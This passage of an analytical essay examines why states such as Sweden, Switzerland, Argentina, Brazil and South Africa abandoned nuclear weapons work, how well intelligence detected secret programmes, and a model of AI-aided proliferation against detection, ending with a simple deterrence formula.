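Protection research also gave FOA cover for weapons work. In 1960 a government directive forbade research meant to provide a technical and economic basis for making weapons, but that spring and summer AB Atomenergi completed detailed studies for FOA on producing weapons-grade plutonium, including costs and staffing. The journalist Christer Larsson later argued that a small group had deceived parliament. Olof Forssberg, a defence ministry lawyer who investigated for the government, found that FOA had always stayed within its limits. Jonter disagrees with both. He concludes that FOA broke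 the rules a few times, but that the government almost certainly knew. Members of parliament could also have learned about the secret work through their defence committee, though most never looked.

Postponement helped the bomb's opponents more than its supporters. Churches, trade unions and peace groups campaigned against the bomb, and newspapers and magazines published nearly 3,000 articles on the question between 1954 and 1959. Support for a Swedish bomb fell from 40 per cent of Swedes in 1957 to 17 per cent in 1965, while opposition rose from 36 to 69 per cent. Erlander began to have doubts in 1957, and in 1961 he told his foreign minister, Östen Undén, that nuclear weapons would make Sweden more vulnerable. He did not say so publicly, because he wanted the other parties to agree first.

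Military support also weakened. The army and navy expected the air force to get most of the money for nuclear weapons, while some air force officers feared they would lose a new fighter aircraft if Sweden built the bomb. In 1965 the Supreme Commander called the bomb a political matter and asked only for research funds. When the military then sought 6 million kronor to prepare for possible production, the government granted 3 million and restricted it to other defence studies. Jonter treats that refusal, in the 1966 budget, as the practical end of the plans. Sweden signed the NPT in August 1968.

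### What Washington knew about Sweden

American analysts watched Sweden for a decade, at times overestimating and at times underestimating its pursuit of nuclear weapons. In May 1957 State Department intelligence predicted that Sweden would probably develop them within ten years, according to Burr's *Questions Pondered by State Department Intelligence in Recently Declassified Reports*. The American intelligence agencies' joint *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 4–3–61* (1961) reported signs that Sweden was planning a plutonium separation plant, but said the country had avoided any clear decision on weapons. In June 1963 the CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963) said that Sweden had so far limited its programme to "demonstrably peaceful purposes", although the Swedish military had by then estimated the cost of an arsenal of 100 bombs.

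Two months later Hughes (1963), the State Department's intelligence chief, suggested in *Sweden Still Faces Question of Acquiring Nuclear Weapons* that Sweden might in the future do some weapons research under the guise of studying defence. FOA had already been doing this for years. Burr thinks that American intelligence may not have known about the military's detailed planning or that Erlander had turned against the bomb in 1961.

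The United States therefore never confronted Sweden with a discovery, although it did confront South Korea and Taiwan. It could oppose a Swedish bomb without secret intelligence because the Swedes were debating one in their newspapers. The National Security Council's *Statement of U.S. Policy Toward Scandinavia*, adopted in 1960, noted that Sweden had started basic research on nuclear weapons. It called for discouraging Sweden from making its own while offering to sell it modern arms without nuclear warheads. Sweden came to depend on American missile technology, which it stood to lose if it built a bomb.

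Fuel gave the Americans more influence. Sweden had planned to run heavy-water reactors on its own natural uranium, so that no supplier could limit what it did with the plutonium. At the end of the 1950s the United States cut the price of enriched uranium, which it sold only to buyers who promised not to use it for weapons and accepted inspections. This gave Swedish industry a strong financial reason to prefer the American fuel. In January 1963 Glenn Seaborg, head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, denied to the Swedish scientist Jan Rydberg that the price had a political purpose, then asked whether Sweden was planning a bomb. In 2001 Jonter left open whether the price cut was a deliberate strategy against proliferation, but in 2019 he wrote that it was.

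The risk of detection helped to close off Sweden's route to plutonium through civilian reactors. Defence planners had wanted to use a large civilian reactor at Marviken, but its first load of fuel was now likely to be American. They considered switching to Swedish uranium later. According to a record of their meeting, this would mean delay and much higher costs, and it "could hardly be concealed".

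Sweden could still have built a separate military reactor. In 1965 the armed forces estimated that a programme based on one would cost 1,950 million kronor, less than their estimate for a nuclear programme two years earlier. The government refused even to prepare for it. Opposition in the Social Democratic party and among voters explains this refusal better than the fuel agreements do, since American inspectors would have had no right to enter a reactor that used only Swedish materials.

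American protection may also have mattered, though it did not depend on detection. Under the 1960 policy, the United States was to be prepared to help Sweden if the Soviet bloc attacked it alone. Jonter found no evidence that Washington told the Swedish government this, but Swedish commanders seem to have noticed a change in American attitudes and concluded that the American nuclear umbrella covered them. That made it easier for them and the Conservatives to give up on a Swedish bomb.

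Sweden would very probably still have stopped if no foreign government had known about the research, though it might have taken a few years longer because the military would have had a cheaper source of plutonium. If Sweden had gone ahead, outsiders would soon have found out, because a democracy could hardly have hidden a reprocessing plant and 100 bombs. But discovery by Swedes did more to stop the programme than discovery by foreigners, once the question moved beyond a closed circle to the parties and the public. Erlander's personal role makes the outcome less certain, since Jonter finds it hard to imagine that Sweden would have reversed its plans without Erlander's skilful management.

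### Switzerland

Switzerland, another neutral country, did much less and took longer to give up. After the Second World War, its government secretly asked a commission of scientists to study atomic weapons. In July 1958 the government said publicly that the army should have the most effective weapons, including nuclear ones. Swiss voters rejected a constitutional ban on nuclear weapons by about two to one in 1962, and in 1963 they rejected a proposal to require a referendum before the country acquired any.

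Military planners went on to study how Switzerland could make a bomb, but it never built a plant to make weapons material. In 1964 a scandal over the cost of Mirage fighters, which might have carried the bombs, damaged the armed forces' standing with parliament. Switzerland signed the NPT in 1969 and ratified it in 1977. A small official committee continued to study the nuclear option until 1988.

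The Swiss government had announced its interest in nuclear weapons, so outsiders did not have to discover it. The 1961 American estimate nevertheless listed Switzerland among the countries unlikely to start a weapons programme soon, partly because of the cost. Its table also showed no domestic uranium, so Switzerland would have had to import it, probably with its suppliers' knowledge. That may have discouraged the planners. However, there is no known American ultimatum, and the Swiss dropped the idea gradually over more than twenty years, which fits fading interest better than fear of being caught.

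Switzerland is also a poor example of restraint based on norms. Its voters refused to ban nuclear weapons while Swedish opinion was turning against a Swedish bomb. The Swiss held back mostly because the bomb seemed expensive and less and less necessary.

### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil were rivals, but they had not fought each other since the early 1850s. Both refused to join the NPT, which they thought unfair to countries without nuclear weapons. In a 1957 report that Burr published, State Department analysts judged that Brazil was the only Latin American country that could make nuclear weapons within ten years, and then only with substantial foreign help. They saw no sign that it wanted to. Ten years later, when Brazil signed the treaty making Latin America a nuclear-free zone, it said it intended to produce its own nuclear explosives for engineering projects such as excavation,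 although a device for that purpose would differ little from a bomb.

In 1978 Argentina's military government began building a secret enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia. A new American law that year had cut off its supply of enriched uranium for research reactors. The United States was watching Argentina's nuclear programme but concentrated on reprocessing and missed the plant. It learned of Pilcaniyeu in November 1983, when Carlos Castro Madero, the admiral who ran the atomic energy commission, announced that Argentina could enrich uranium. Argentina had told Brazil's president beforehand. Argentina's elected president, Raúl Alfonsín, was due to take office three weeks after the announcement.

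Brazil also agreed in 1975 to buy reactors and fuel plants from West Germany, all under safeguards, but from 1979 its armed forces ran a secret effort that Brazilians call the parallel programme, which was closed to inspectors. The navy developed centrifuges and first enriched uranium in 1982. In 1986 a Brazilian newspaper reported that the air force had dug a deep shaft at Cachimbo, in the Amazon, which looked suitable for a nuclear test. President José Sarney announced the enrichment work in September 1987, after informing Argentina's president, Raúl Alfonsín.

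Historians disagree about whether Argentina or Brazil had a nuclear weapons programme. Argentina's scientists and officers wanted independence and prestige, and there is no good evidence that any government there ordered a bomb. The case against Brazil's armed forces is stronger because of the shaft at Cachimbo. The safest description of both countries is that the government was acquiring the means to make a bomb but had not decided to make one.

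Argentina and Brazil began to reassure each other before either was a democracy. In 1979 they settled a dispute over dams on the Paraná river, and in 1980 their military presidents signed a nuclear cooperation agreement. Brazil's sympathy for Argentina during the Falklands war of 1982 improved relations further. Two later civilian presidents, Alfonsín of Argentina and Sarney of Brazil, showed each other their enrichment plants, the kind of plant that had caused the most suspicion. In July 1987 Alfonsín took Sarney to see Pilcaniyeu, and the following April Sarney invited Alfonsín to the opening of the navy's enrichment centre at Iperó, near São Paulo.

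Their successors turned these visits into inspections. In September 1990 President Fernando Collor went to Cachimbo and ceremonially closed the shaft. In July 1991 Argentina and Brazil agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). The agency sends Brazilian inspectors to check Argentina's nuclear material and Argentine inspectors to check Brazil's. That December the two countries also accepted IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

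Detection did not cause this change in Argentina. Its government disclosed a plant that the Americans had missed, and other countries could not have forced it to stop work they did not know about. Brazil's disclosure was less clearly voluntary, since journalists had already exposed Cachimbo and foreign officials suspected military work. But nobody had given Sarney an ultimatum, and he revealed the enrichment to celebrate it.

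Outside pressure mattered more to the final agreements. Both countries had large debts by 1990 and wanted Western technology. Germany, Brazil's main nuclear supplier, said that year that it would allow new nuclear exports only to buyers with safeguards at all their nuclear sites. This gave Collor and Argentina's president, Carlos Menem, a commercial reason to accept inspectors. But outside pressure does not explain why their predecessors began opening secret plants to each other in 1987.

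The years from 1983 to 1991 are therefore unusually good evidence of restraint without monitoring. Argentina and Brazil each had an enrichment plant that no international inspector could enter, and neither built a bomb. The evidence would be stronger if the plants had worked better. Argentina's plant at Pilcaniyeu had constant technical problems, and Brazil's centrifuges produced only small amounts of enriched uranium, so neither government had to decide what to do with enough material for a weapon.

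Argentina and Brazil then chose to be inspected. Neither had wanted the bomb enough to build it, but each wanted proof that the other felt the same way and that the other's officers would not change their minds under a later government. Monitoring may have helped their restraint last, though it did not create it. Because monitoring may have had this effect, their record since 1991 cannot show what either would have done unobserved.

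### South Africa: detected in 1977

South Africa went furthest of the five. It enriched uranium at Valindaba, near Pretoria, and drilled two shafts for nuclear tests in the Kalahari. In the summer of 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted the test site. The Soviet government told the United States, and American satellites confirmed the finding. On 19 August the American secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, wrote to South Africa's foreign minister, Pik Botha. Botha later said the American ambassador had shown him ten to twelve photographs of the site. On 23 August President Jimmy Carter announced that South Africa had promised not to test. The next day South Africa's prime minister, John Vorster, said his government was still seriously considering joining the NPT.

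South Africa cancelled the test because it was discovered, but continued the weapons programme. In 1979 a government committee recommended that the country acquire a credible deterrent, and Armscor, the state arms company, took over designing and producing the weapons. Its nuclear weapons plants employed at most about 300 people, who had completed six bombs by 1989. American analysts estimated the depth of the second Kalahari shaft to within about 50 metres from satellite pictures, but they apparently never identified the ordinary-looking building where Armscor assembled the weapons.

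The United States had little left to threaten South Africa with. It had already held up nuclear fuel shipments, and in November 1977 the United Nations imposed a mandatory arms embargo because of apartheid. South Africa had no American troops or security guarantee to lose. Isolation seems to have made its leaders more determined to have a nuclear weapon.

South Africa's leaders also saw some advantage in being suspected. In 1978 P. W. Botha, then defence minister, approved a strategy with three stages. South Africa would at first neither confirm nor deny that it had the bomb. If enemy forces threatened its territory, it would secretly tell the United States and other Western powers, hoping they would intervene. If that failed, it would test a bomb or display one openly. Under this plan the weapons were useless unless outsiders eventually believed they existed, so a government that wanted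 to keep them had no reason to fear every leak.

### Why South Africa gave up its weapons

F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and decided within months to end South Africa's nuclear weapons programme. The country took its bombs apart in 1990 and 1991, and joined the NPT in July 1991. *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb* (Liberman 2001) draws on dozens of interviews with officials to examine how security, the interests of the country's organisations, and international pressure influenced its nuclear policy.

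The threat to South Africa had declined. Its leaders had justified the bomb by pointing to Soviet influence in southern Africa and Cuban troops in Angola, where South African forces were fighting. In December 1988 South Africa, Cuba and Angola signed an agreement under which the Cubans would leave and South Africa would give up control of Namibia. The Soviet Union was also losing interest in the region. *Out of (South) Africa* concludes from South Africa's experience that outside powers that want other such states to disarm should help them resolve their main regional security concerns.

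The peace agreement made it safe for South Africa to disarm, but does not fully explain why it did. P. W. Botha, by then president, stayed in office for eight months after signing it and did not order the weapons scrapped. A stroke in January 1989 had weakened him, so his inaction is only moderate evidence that he would have kept them. Meanwhile, Armscor was still expanding its nuclear weapons plant and working on missiles.

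The change of leader therefore also mattered. De Klerk intended to negotiate an end to white rule, and in February 1990 he released Nelson Mandela and gave the written order to dismantle the bombs. He wanted South Africa to rejoin the world, which it could not easily do as an undeclared nuclear power. *White Elephants* (Babbage 2004) compares the view that South Africa disarmed because the threat had receded with the view that it did so to show Western democracies that it belonged among them. The two views are compatible, since a country that feels safer can give more weight to its reputation.

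Many people have suspected that the white government had another motive, which was to keep a black-led government from inheriting the bomb. De Klerk denied this, but a leader with that motive would have had good reason to hide it. The timing fits the suspicion, but it fits the other explanations equally well. If the suspicion is right, South Africa still disarmed for reasons of its own, though hardly out of respect for norms against nuclear weapons.

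Sanctions influenced South Africa's nuclear programme mostly by putting pressure on apartheid. By the late 1980s, foreign governments and banks had imposed severe economic costs on the country, chiefly to end white rule rather than the nuclear programme. The sanctions pushed de Klerk towards reform, which helped to remove the circumstances in which the bomb had seemed useful. They would have done so even if no foreign government had suspected a bomb. The programme had also continued under sanctions for more than a decade.

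Outside suspicion had a smaller role. Western governments had believed since 1977 that South Africa could make a bomb, and they wanted it to join the NPT, but de Klerk's predecessors had lived with that suspicion for twelve years. Membership meant inspections at Valindaba, where inspectors could learn from the records how much weapons-grade uranium South Africa had made, so de Klerk could not join and safely keep six bombs. This helps to explain why he had them dismantled before South Africa signed. But he chose to sign, and until he did, South Africa broke no promise under the treaty by having the weapons.

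Suspicion contributed more to South Africa's disclosure of its weapons than to its disarmament. At first de Klerk kept the programme secret. He had documents about it destroyed, according to an H-Diplo/ISSF book review, and for nearly two years after joining the NPT his government hid that it had ever built weapons. Meanwhile, inspectors were trying to reconcile South Africa's stated stock of enriched uranium with what Valindaba could have produced, and journalists and Mandela's party, the African National Congress, were asking questions. On 24 March 1993, de Klerk announced that South Africa had built and dismantled six weapons. Pabian, who had followed the programme for the US Department of Energy for over twenty years, called the announcement surprising in *South Africa's Nuclear Weapon Program* (1995).

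De Klerk would probably have scrapped the weapons even if no outsider had suspected them. The threat had gone, he was dismantling the political system they protected, and keeping them would have complicated his negotiations at home and his diplomacy abroad. But he might have scrapped them without admitting that they had existed. According to *Detect, Dismantle, and Disarm*, the IAEA learned of the weapons from South Africa's own admission, not from routine safeguards. Inspectors then verified the disarmament fairly quickly because his government wanted them to succeed.

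## How much secret nuclear work went unseen?

Detection can explain a state's restraint only if outsiders noticed its secret work, or if its leaders expected them to. American intelligence missed Argentina's enrichment plant and never identified the building where South Africa assembled its bombs. If such misses were common, and most of the programmes that went unseen still ended without a bomb, something other than discovery must have ended those programmes.

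### How often the estimates were right

Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount studied American intelligence on 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons. Their conference paper, *Misunderestimation* (2006), reports that the United States overestimated these programmes much more often than it underestimated them or judged them correctly. Koch, in *Weapons grade*, reports that Montgomery later counted nine overestimates out of 16, including Libya, North Korea and Iran. Montgomery and Mount think the errors arose mainly because policy distorted the analysis. Warnings about North Korean enrichment, for example, grew more ominous in the early 2000s as relations with Washington worsened.

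Montgomery still doubted those warnings in 2010. That November, North Korea showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker a new centrifuge plant (Arms Control Wonk, 2014), so at least one of the nine overestimates may have been closer to the truth than he thought.

Alex Bollfrass, a political scientist, reached nearly the opposite result when he compared how well American, British, and East and West German agencies had tracked nuclear programmes during the Cold War. He reported in Good Authority in 2018 that American and British estimates were correct well over 90 per cent of the time, while continental European agencies were wrong half the time. The errors were also in the opposite direction, with underestimates ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s.

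Both results can be true because the studies count different things. Montgomery and Mount score each country as a whole and include only those thought to have sought a bomb, while Bollfrass counts individual estimates. Suppose analysts correctly report each year for nineteen years that a country has no reprocessing plant, then wrongly predict in the twentieth that it will have a bomb within five years. Their estimates would be right 95 per cent of the time, but a study that scores countries might record an overestimate.

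Whether analysts underestimate or overestimate a program also depends on the question being asked. They can miss an existing plant and still expect a bomb too soon. Hansen (2011), in *Intelligence and Nuclear Proliferation*, lists Libya among the cases that surprised observers, while Montgomery lists it among the overestimates. Both can be right, because outsiders were slow to learn what Libya was buying and overestimated its ability to use those purchases.

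Neither study shows how well analysts judged what governments intended, which matters more for restraint. In *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, Miller (2021) scored close to 200 American assessments of foreign countries' nuclear intentions, made between 1957 and 1966. Miller counted an assessment as correct if it gave better than even odds to something that happened within the stated period, or worse than even odds to something that did not. Close to 80 per cent were correct. The online appendix shows that accuracy rose from 39 per cent in 1957 to 92 per cent in 1960. A similar estimate from 1974 scored 89 per cent, so the improvement seems to have lasted. Miller attributes it to analysts learning from their early failures, when they had expected far too many countries to seek the bomb.

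These scores somewhat overstate the analysts' skill. By the appendix's figures, someone who always predicted restraint would have been right in 64 per cent of the assessments made from 1960 to 1966. The analysts did much better, at 87 per cent. But of the 56 assessments where predicting restraint would have been wrong, they still predicted it in 13, about a quarter. The only testable assessment of South Korea was one of the errors.

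Bollfrass also found that the agencies were worse at judging programmes that were large and complex, produced nuclear energy or relied heavily on imports. They did better where IAEA inspections were stricter, even if the inspectors were only checking the accounts of declared plants. The finding about nuclear energy complicates Miller's argument that power reactors make a parallel weapons programme easier to detect. Reactors may draw attention to a country while making its purposes harder to judge.

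### Iraq, missed and then imagined

Intelligence agencies' largest miss was in Iraq. After Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein ordered his scientists to build a nuclear weapon in secret. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq. The project eventually cost about a billion dollars, and Western intelligence and the IAEA found it by accident only at the end of the Gulf War in 1991, according to Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*.

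How much this miss mattered depends on how close Iraq was to a bomb. By 1991 it had produced only tiny amounts of enriched uranium, none of it highly enriched. The IAEA concluded in 1997 that Iraq might have built a weapon from its own material by 1994 at the earliest, if nobody had interrupted the work. Hymans thinks even this estimate overstated Iraq's prospects, because Saddam's distrustful management had worn down the scientists. He points out that during the war the regime made its leading nuclear workers stay inside their plants as human shields, which suggests that Saddam was not relying on them.

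Braut-Hegghammer disagrees. She describes a chaotic programme that had begun to make progress after a reorganisation in the late 1980s, when Saddam's son-in-law took charge and started buying equipment abroad. She thinks Iraq would most likely have acquired nuclear weapons in the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait. If she is right, a war fought for other reasons stopped an Iraqi bomb that outsiders had not foreseen. Hymans answers this kind of argument by saying that the invasion was so typical of Saddam that imagining him without it means imagining a different ruler. He may be right, but detection still does not explain why Iraq failed to get the bomb, because the discovery came after the war.

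South Korea's later experiments were tiny by comparison. In 1982 its scientists separated less than a gram of plutonium, and in 2000 others enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium. Outsiders learned what had happened only after Seoul declared the work in 2004, although the United States had been watching the country's nuclear research for thirty years. Work on this scale needs only a laboratory, which makes it easy to miss but also leaves a country a long way from a bomb.

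The worst false alarm was also in Iraq, and the earlier miss helped cause it. American officials had overlooked one Iraqi programme and spent the 1990s suspecting that Saddam was hiding another. Hymans calls the fear of finding out too late a key reason for the 2003 invasion. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq and told the Security Council the following March that they had found no evidence of a revived programme. The United States invaded that month, and its own investigators later found no such programme either.

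The Iraq War killed nearly 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqis. According to Koch, President George W. Bush told ABC News that going to war on faulty intelligence was the biggest regret of his presidency. The error probably also damaged nonproliferation somewhat. A leader who fears discovery has a reason to hold back only if holding back keeps him safe, and the United States overthrew Saddam over a programme he no longer had.

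Bollfrass calls the 2003 estimate a major exception to the usual underestimation. The estimate did not lead to quick reform of the intelligence system. The New York Times' *Pentagon Study Finds Agencies Ill Equipped to Detect Foreign Nuclear Efforts* (2014) reported that a three-year Pentagon study had found American intelligence agencies "not yet organized or fully equipped" to detect foreign powers developing nuclear weapons.

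### Kemp's argument from centrifuges

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former State Department adviser, thinks nonproliferation policy relies too much on controlling technology. After examining 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewing technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, he concluded that technology had stopped being a serious barrier during the 1970s and 1980s. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that he counted 14 countries that acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. Kemp writes in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that a secret centrifuge programme is "enormously difficult" to detect.

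Most of the countries that could have gone on to build nuclear weapons did not. If export controls could not have stopped them and outsiders could not reliably detect their work, their restraint presumably came from their own motives. Kemp therefore recommends that governments weaken the motives for seeking weapons by reducing security threats and strengthening the norm against the bomb.

The first difficulty with this inference is that a state can develop a centrifuge without secretly building a weapon. Italy and Sweden both developed centrifuges, which the NPT allows. A government that went on to build a bomb would also have needed a larger plant, a weapons team and a way to deliver the weapon, and each would have given outsiders another chance to notice. Kemp's evidence is good for judging how many states could have started this way, but weaker for judging how many could have built a bomb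 undetected.

Kemp's explanation of states' motives also depends on their expecting secret nuclear work to be discovered. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that many states have strong economic and security ties with countries such as the United States, and that most of them probably prefer those ties to a nuclear weapon. But a state that works on a bomb in secret keeps its ties until somebody finds out. If its leaders were certain of secrecy, they would not have to choose between the ties and the weapon, at least until they wanted an enemy to know about it.

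Unlike the ties, norms can work without detection, since a leader who thinks nuclear weapons are wrong will abstain whether or not anyone is watching. Kemp also credits norms, though he mentions them after the ties. He adds that most countries seem satisfied with being able to build a weapon if they ever need one. That limits demand for the weapons themselves, and it matches what Taiwan appears to have wanted.

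The states that most wanted weapons also did not always take the route that Kemp considers hardest to police. Libya bought its centrifuges from Khan's smuggling network, and those purchases led to its detection. Kemp accepts that Libya, and possibly Iraq, lacked the institutions to run a research programme, but he expects this weakness to hold back only a small subset of future proliferators.

### States that tried and failed

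Hymans thinks incapacity is much more common than that. His explanation is an alternative to both demand and detection, because a state may want a bomb badly, escape notice and still fail to make one. He counts 17 dedicated weapons projects since the start of the nuclear age, meaning ones to which a country's highest leaders had clearly committed. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that began later succeeded, and they took about seventeen years.

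Later projects were slower even though the science was no longer secret and suppliers were easier to find, which suggests that technical difficulty was not the main obstacle. Hymans gives the NPT and its inspectors little credit for the slowdown, since it began while inspections were still weak. Money does not explain it either. At the start of their projects, the states that failed had an average income per person of $5,520 in 1990 dollars, compared with $3,773 for the states that succeeded.

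Hymans blames management. Most of the early projects were in countries whose institutions protected scientists from political interference, and most of the later ones were in countries where a ruler could overrule anyone. Such rulers set impossible deadlines, promote flatterers and punish bad news, and they interfere more the more they want the bomb. China under Mao Zedong looks like a counterexample, since it tested a bomb in 1964, nine years after starting. Hymans argues that the project's head, General Nie Rongzhen, shielded his experts from Mao's politics, and that without Nie's unusual skill the work would still have been unfinished in 1966, when the Cultural Revolution would have disrupted it.

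Foreign help has not reliably made up for bad management. Montgomery told Koch that many of the states that tried and failed to build nuclear weapons, such as Libya and Iraq, "had a lot of assistance". He thinks such help is often counterproductive, and he compared parts states buy secretly to used cars.

However, Hymans's success rates alone do not distinguish projects that failed through incapacity from those that stopped because they were detected. He measures a failed project by how long it lasted before someone shut it down, whatever the reason. A project that closed under foreign pressure therefore counts against the later group as much as one that failed on its own. Taiwan's scientists, for example, were making good progress when the Americans intervened in 1988, and bad management does not explain why they stopped.

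Slow work also gives outsiders more time to discover a project. If they had a one-in-ten chance each year (a figure invented for illustration), a seven-year project would stay hidden about 48 per cent of the time and a seventeen-year project only about 17 per cent. Incompetence and detection can therefore both help prevent a bomb. Delays kept Iraq from building one before the war exposed its programme, and they left Libya with little to give up when the CIA and MI6 found its supplier.

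Hymans's argument also leaves less restraint to explain. He doubts the assumption, held by many analysts, that more than forty states could build a bomb within a few years if they wished. A government that tries for twenty years and fails has not shown restraint, and one that never tried might have failed as well. His argument is weakest for countries such as Sweden, Japan and Germany, which had the kind of institutions he says produce bombs efficiently. Their restraint still has to be explained by motives, outside pressure or both.

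### The programmes nobody can count

All these counts leave out programmes that nobody found and no government admitted. This omission also distorts studies of accuracy, which check old estimates against the known history. If a secret programme was abandoned and never revealed, analysts who missed it get credit for correctly predicting restraint.

Most of the programmes missing from the record probably ended without either a bomb or a discovery. A state that builds a bomb usually tests it, hints at it or lets others suspect it, because a weapon cannot deter an enemy who is unaware of it. South Africa came closest to keeping a finished arsenal out of the record, but Western governments had suspected it for years. Small or abandoned efforts can stay hidden for good. Adding the missing programmes would therefore reduce the share of reversals that discovery explains.

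Programmes that came to light by other means offer a rough check on the intelligence agencies' record. A war exposed Iraq's programme, and governments disclosed Argentina's enrichment plant, South Korea's experiments and South Africa's six bombs. Of these four, the United States had previously identified only the South African weapons effort, and it had missed important parts of that. One in four is a much worse record than 90 per cent. But the sample is very small, and it is biased because a disclosure attracts most attention when nobody already knew the secret.

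The record probably also misses more secret work in countries without nuclear power reactors, because reactors attract the attention of foreign intelligence agencies. Miller found that states with nuclear power programmes had not been significantly more likely to pursue weapons than states without them. These gaps would strengthen his finding, because the true rate of pursuit among countries without reactors would be higher than the recorded one. The list of states that never pursued weapons would also be less reliable for those countries.

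### Whether detection is keeping up

The past record of detecting secret nuclear programmes is a poor guide to the future if concealment improves faster than detection. Allison and Herzog (2025) modelled this competition in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*. Their model includes technologies that help a state build a weapon with less visible effort, above all AI that can stand in for scarce experts, and technologies that help outsiders notice, such as better satellites and software that looks for suspicious patterns in trade.

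The model gives proliferators a score, P, which starts at 20 in 2025, and detectors a score, D, which starts at 50. The Relative Advantage Index is P − D, so it starts at −30, in the detectors' favour. As the index rises, the chance of detecting a secret programme falls along an S-shaped curve towards a floor of 10 per cent. P grows smoothly and levels off at 120, because expertise cannot replace materials and machinery. D rises in steps, because governments have tended to improve their methods after a crisis. In the basic version, D gains five points in the third year and four in the seventh.

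The expected number of undetected attempts over a period of T years is then

R(T) = ∫₀ᵀ λ(t) [1 − Pr(Dₜ)] dt,

where λ(t) is the rate at which states attempt a secret weapon and Pr(Dₜ) is the chance of detection at time t. The chance of at least one undetected attempt is 1 − e^(−R). Allison and Herzog set λ at 0.05 a year, or one attempt somewhere in the world every twenty years.

They compare three speeds of progress for proliferators, whose capabilities initially double about every 36, 25 or 7 months. At the slowest speed, P overtakes D after a little more than six years. They then add a "moonshot", a large early investment in detection that raises D by 12, 10 and 10 points in years one, three and six, and makes detection respond more sharply to the gap. They also add opportunism, in which the rate of attempts rises up to fourfold once proliferators have a clear advantage.

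| Chance of at least one undetected attempt in ten years | Basic model | With the moonshot | With opportunism | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 36 months | 16% | under 1% | 16% | under 1% |
| Doubling every 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Doubling every 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Investment in detection almost removes the risk when progress is slow but hardly changes it when progress is fast. In the fastest case, P approaches its ceiling of 120 within about three years, while even the moonshot raises D only to 82. When the proliferators' score is growing steeply, making an upgrade two years earlier reduces the risk more than doubling its size does. Allison and Herzog conclude that in the fastest case governments would gain more from controlling the enabling technology, or from giving states less reason to want weapons, than from spending more on detection.

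The percentages look more precise than they are. Nobody has measured P or D, and Allison and Herzog offer the index to organise the problem, not to forecast. The results depend heavily on the minimum chance of detection and on how strongly states respond to an advantage, both of which are guesses. Raising the opportunism setting from 1 to 5 more than doubles the expected number of undetected attempts.

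There is a little more evidence for the rate of attempts. Allison and Herzog count four clear secret efforts uncovered since 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. Excluding Iraq and North Korea, whose programmes began before 1991, gives about 0.06 a year, close to the 0.05 they chose. But this rate omits undiscovered attempts, which the model is meant to estimate. If states have tried more often than the record shows, the risk is higher at every speed.

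An undetected attempt can also fail to produce a bomb. Montgomery has argued that states may struggle to absorb new technologies into their nuclear programmes, as they did with earlier ones. Allison and Herzog reply that AI is different because it is already in wide commercial use, so most states will have people who can work with it. That reply is fair if failing programmes mainly lacked expertise. But Hymans argued that they failed because rulers ignored the experts they had, and better advice would not help a ruler who overrules it.

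## Did fear of discovery keep other states from starting?

A leader who expects outsiders to find secret nuclear work and punish him for it may never order any, so spies would have no program to find. If many leaders have made that choice, the threat of detection may have had its largest effect in the states where there is the least evidence of it.

### Why sanctions look like a failure

American sanctions have rarely stopped a weapons programme that was already under way. In his book *Stopping the Bomb* (2018), Nicholas Miller counted 22 attempts, three of which succeeded. The failures include the sanctions on South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. In an earlier article, *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Miller argued that the threat of sanctions works better than this poor record suggests.

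Miller argues that leaders consider the punishment before they start a programme. The threat deters them if they believe it and if their country depends on the United States for trade, aid or military protection. In his account, the threat became believable in the late 1970s. From 1976 Congress passed laws that cut off American aid to countries dealing in enrichment or reprocessing technology under certain conditions, and in 1978 it made nuclear exports conditional on safeguards at all of a buyer's nuclear sites. After that, only states with little to lose started programmes, so the United States ended up imposing sanctions mostly where they were least likely to work.

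In a roundtable on the book by Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), Fuhrmann compares this to judging speeding fines by the tickets police write, which show only the drivers whom the fine did not deter. He adds that sanctions can still work once imposed if a government misjudged them beforehand. South Korea and Taiwan, for example, began their programmes before the laws existed. Park's government had expected only a mild punishment, which fits this explanation well.

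However, a low success rate does not show that the threat deterred any state. If most states had no interest in the bomb, only determined ones would start, and sanctions would fail against them just as often. Nooruddin (2011) found that, for economic sanctions in general, the unmeasured factors that lead governments to impose them also make them less likely to succeed. Governments also punish selectively. Kaplow (2015) found that states whose treaty memberships show stronger support for nonproliferation are less likely to face sanctions or attacks on their nuclear facilities.

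Miller therefore needs evidence that some states without programmes would otherwise have started one. He looked for it in a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, his own list of American sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. In his dissertation, *Hegemony and Nuclear Proliferation*, Miller (2014) reports that states dependent on the United States were less likely to pursue weapons once the sanctions policy was in place. He concludes that this effect largely accounts for the decline in new programmes. According to Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen states started programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have done so since. Those two were Iran and Iraq, which depended very little on the United States. (The dataset Miller used in 2017 also has Syria starting in 2000.)

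### When is it worth starting?

A simple model shows why fear and lack of interest are so hard to tell apart. Suppose a bomb is worth B to a government and the programme costs K. With probability p, outsiders catch the programme and stop it, in which case the government gets no bomb and also suffers a penalty C. If it never starts, it gains and loses nothing. The expected value of starting is

(1 − p)B − K − pC,

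which is above zero only if

p < (B − K)/(B + C).

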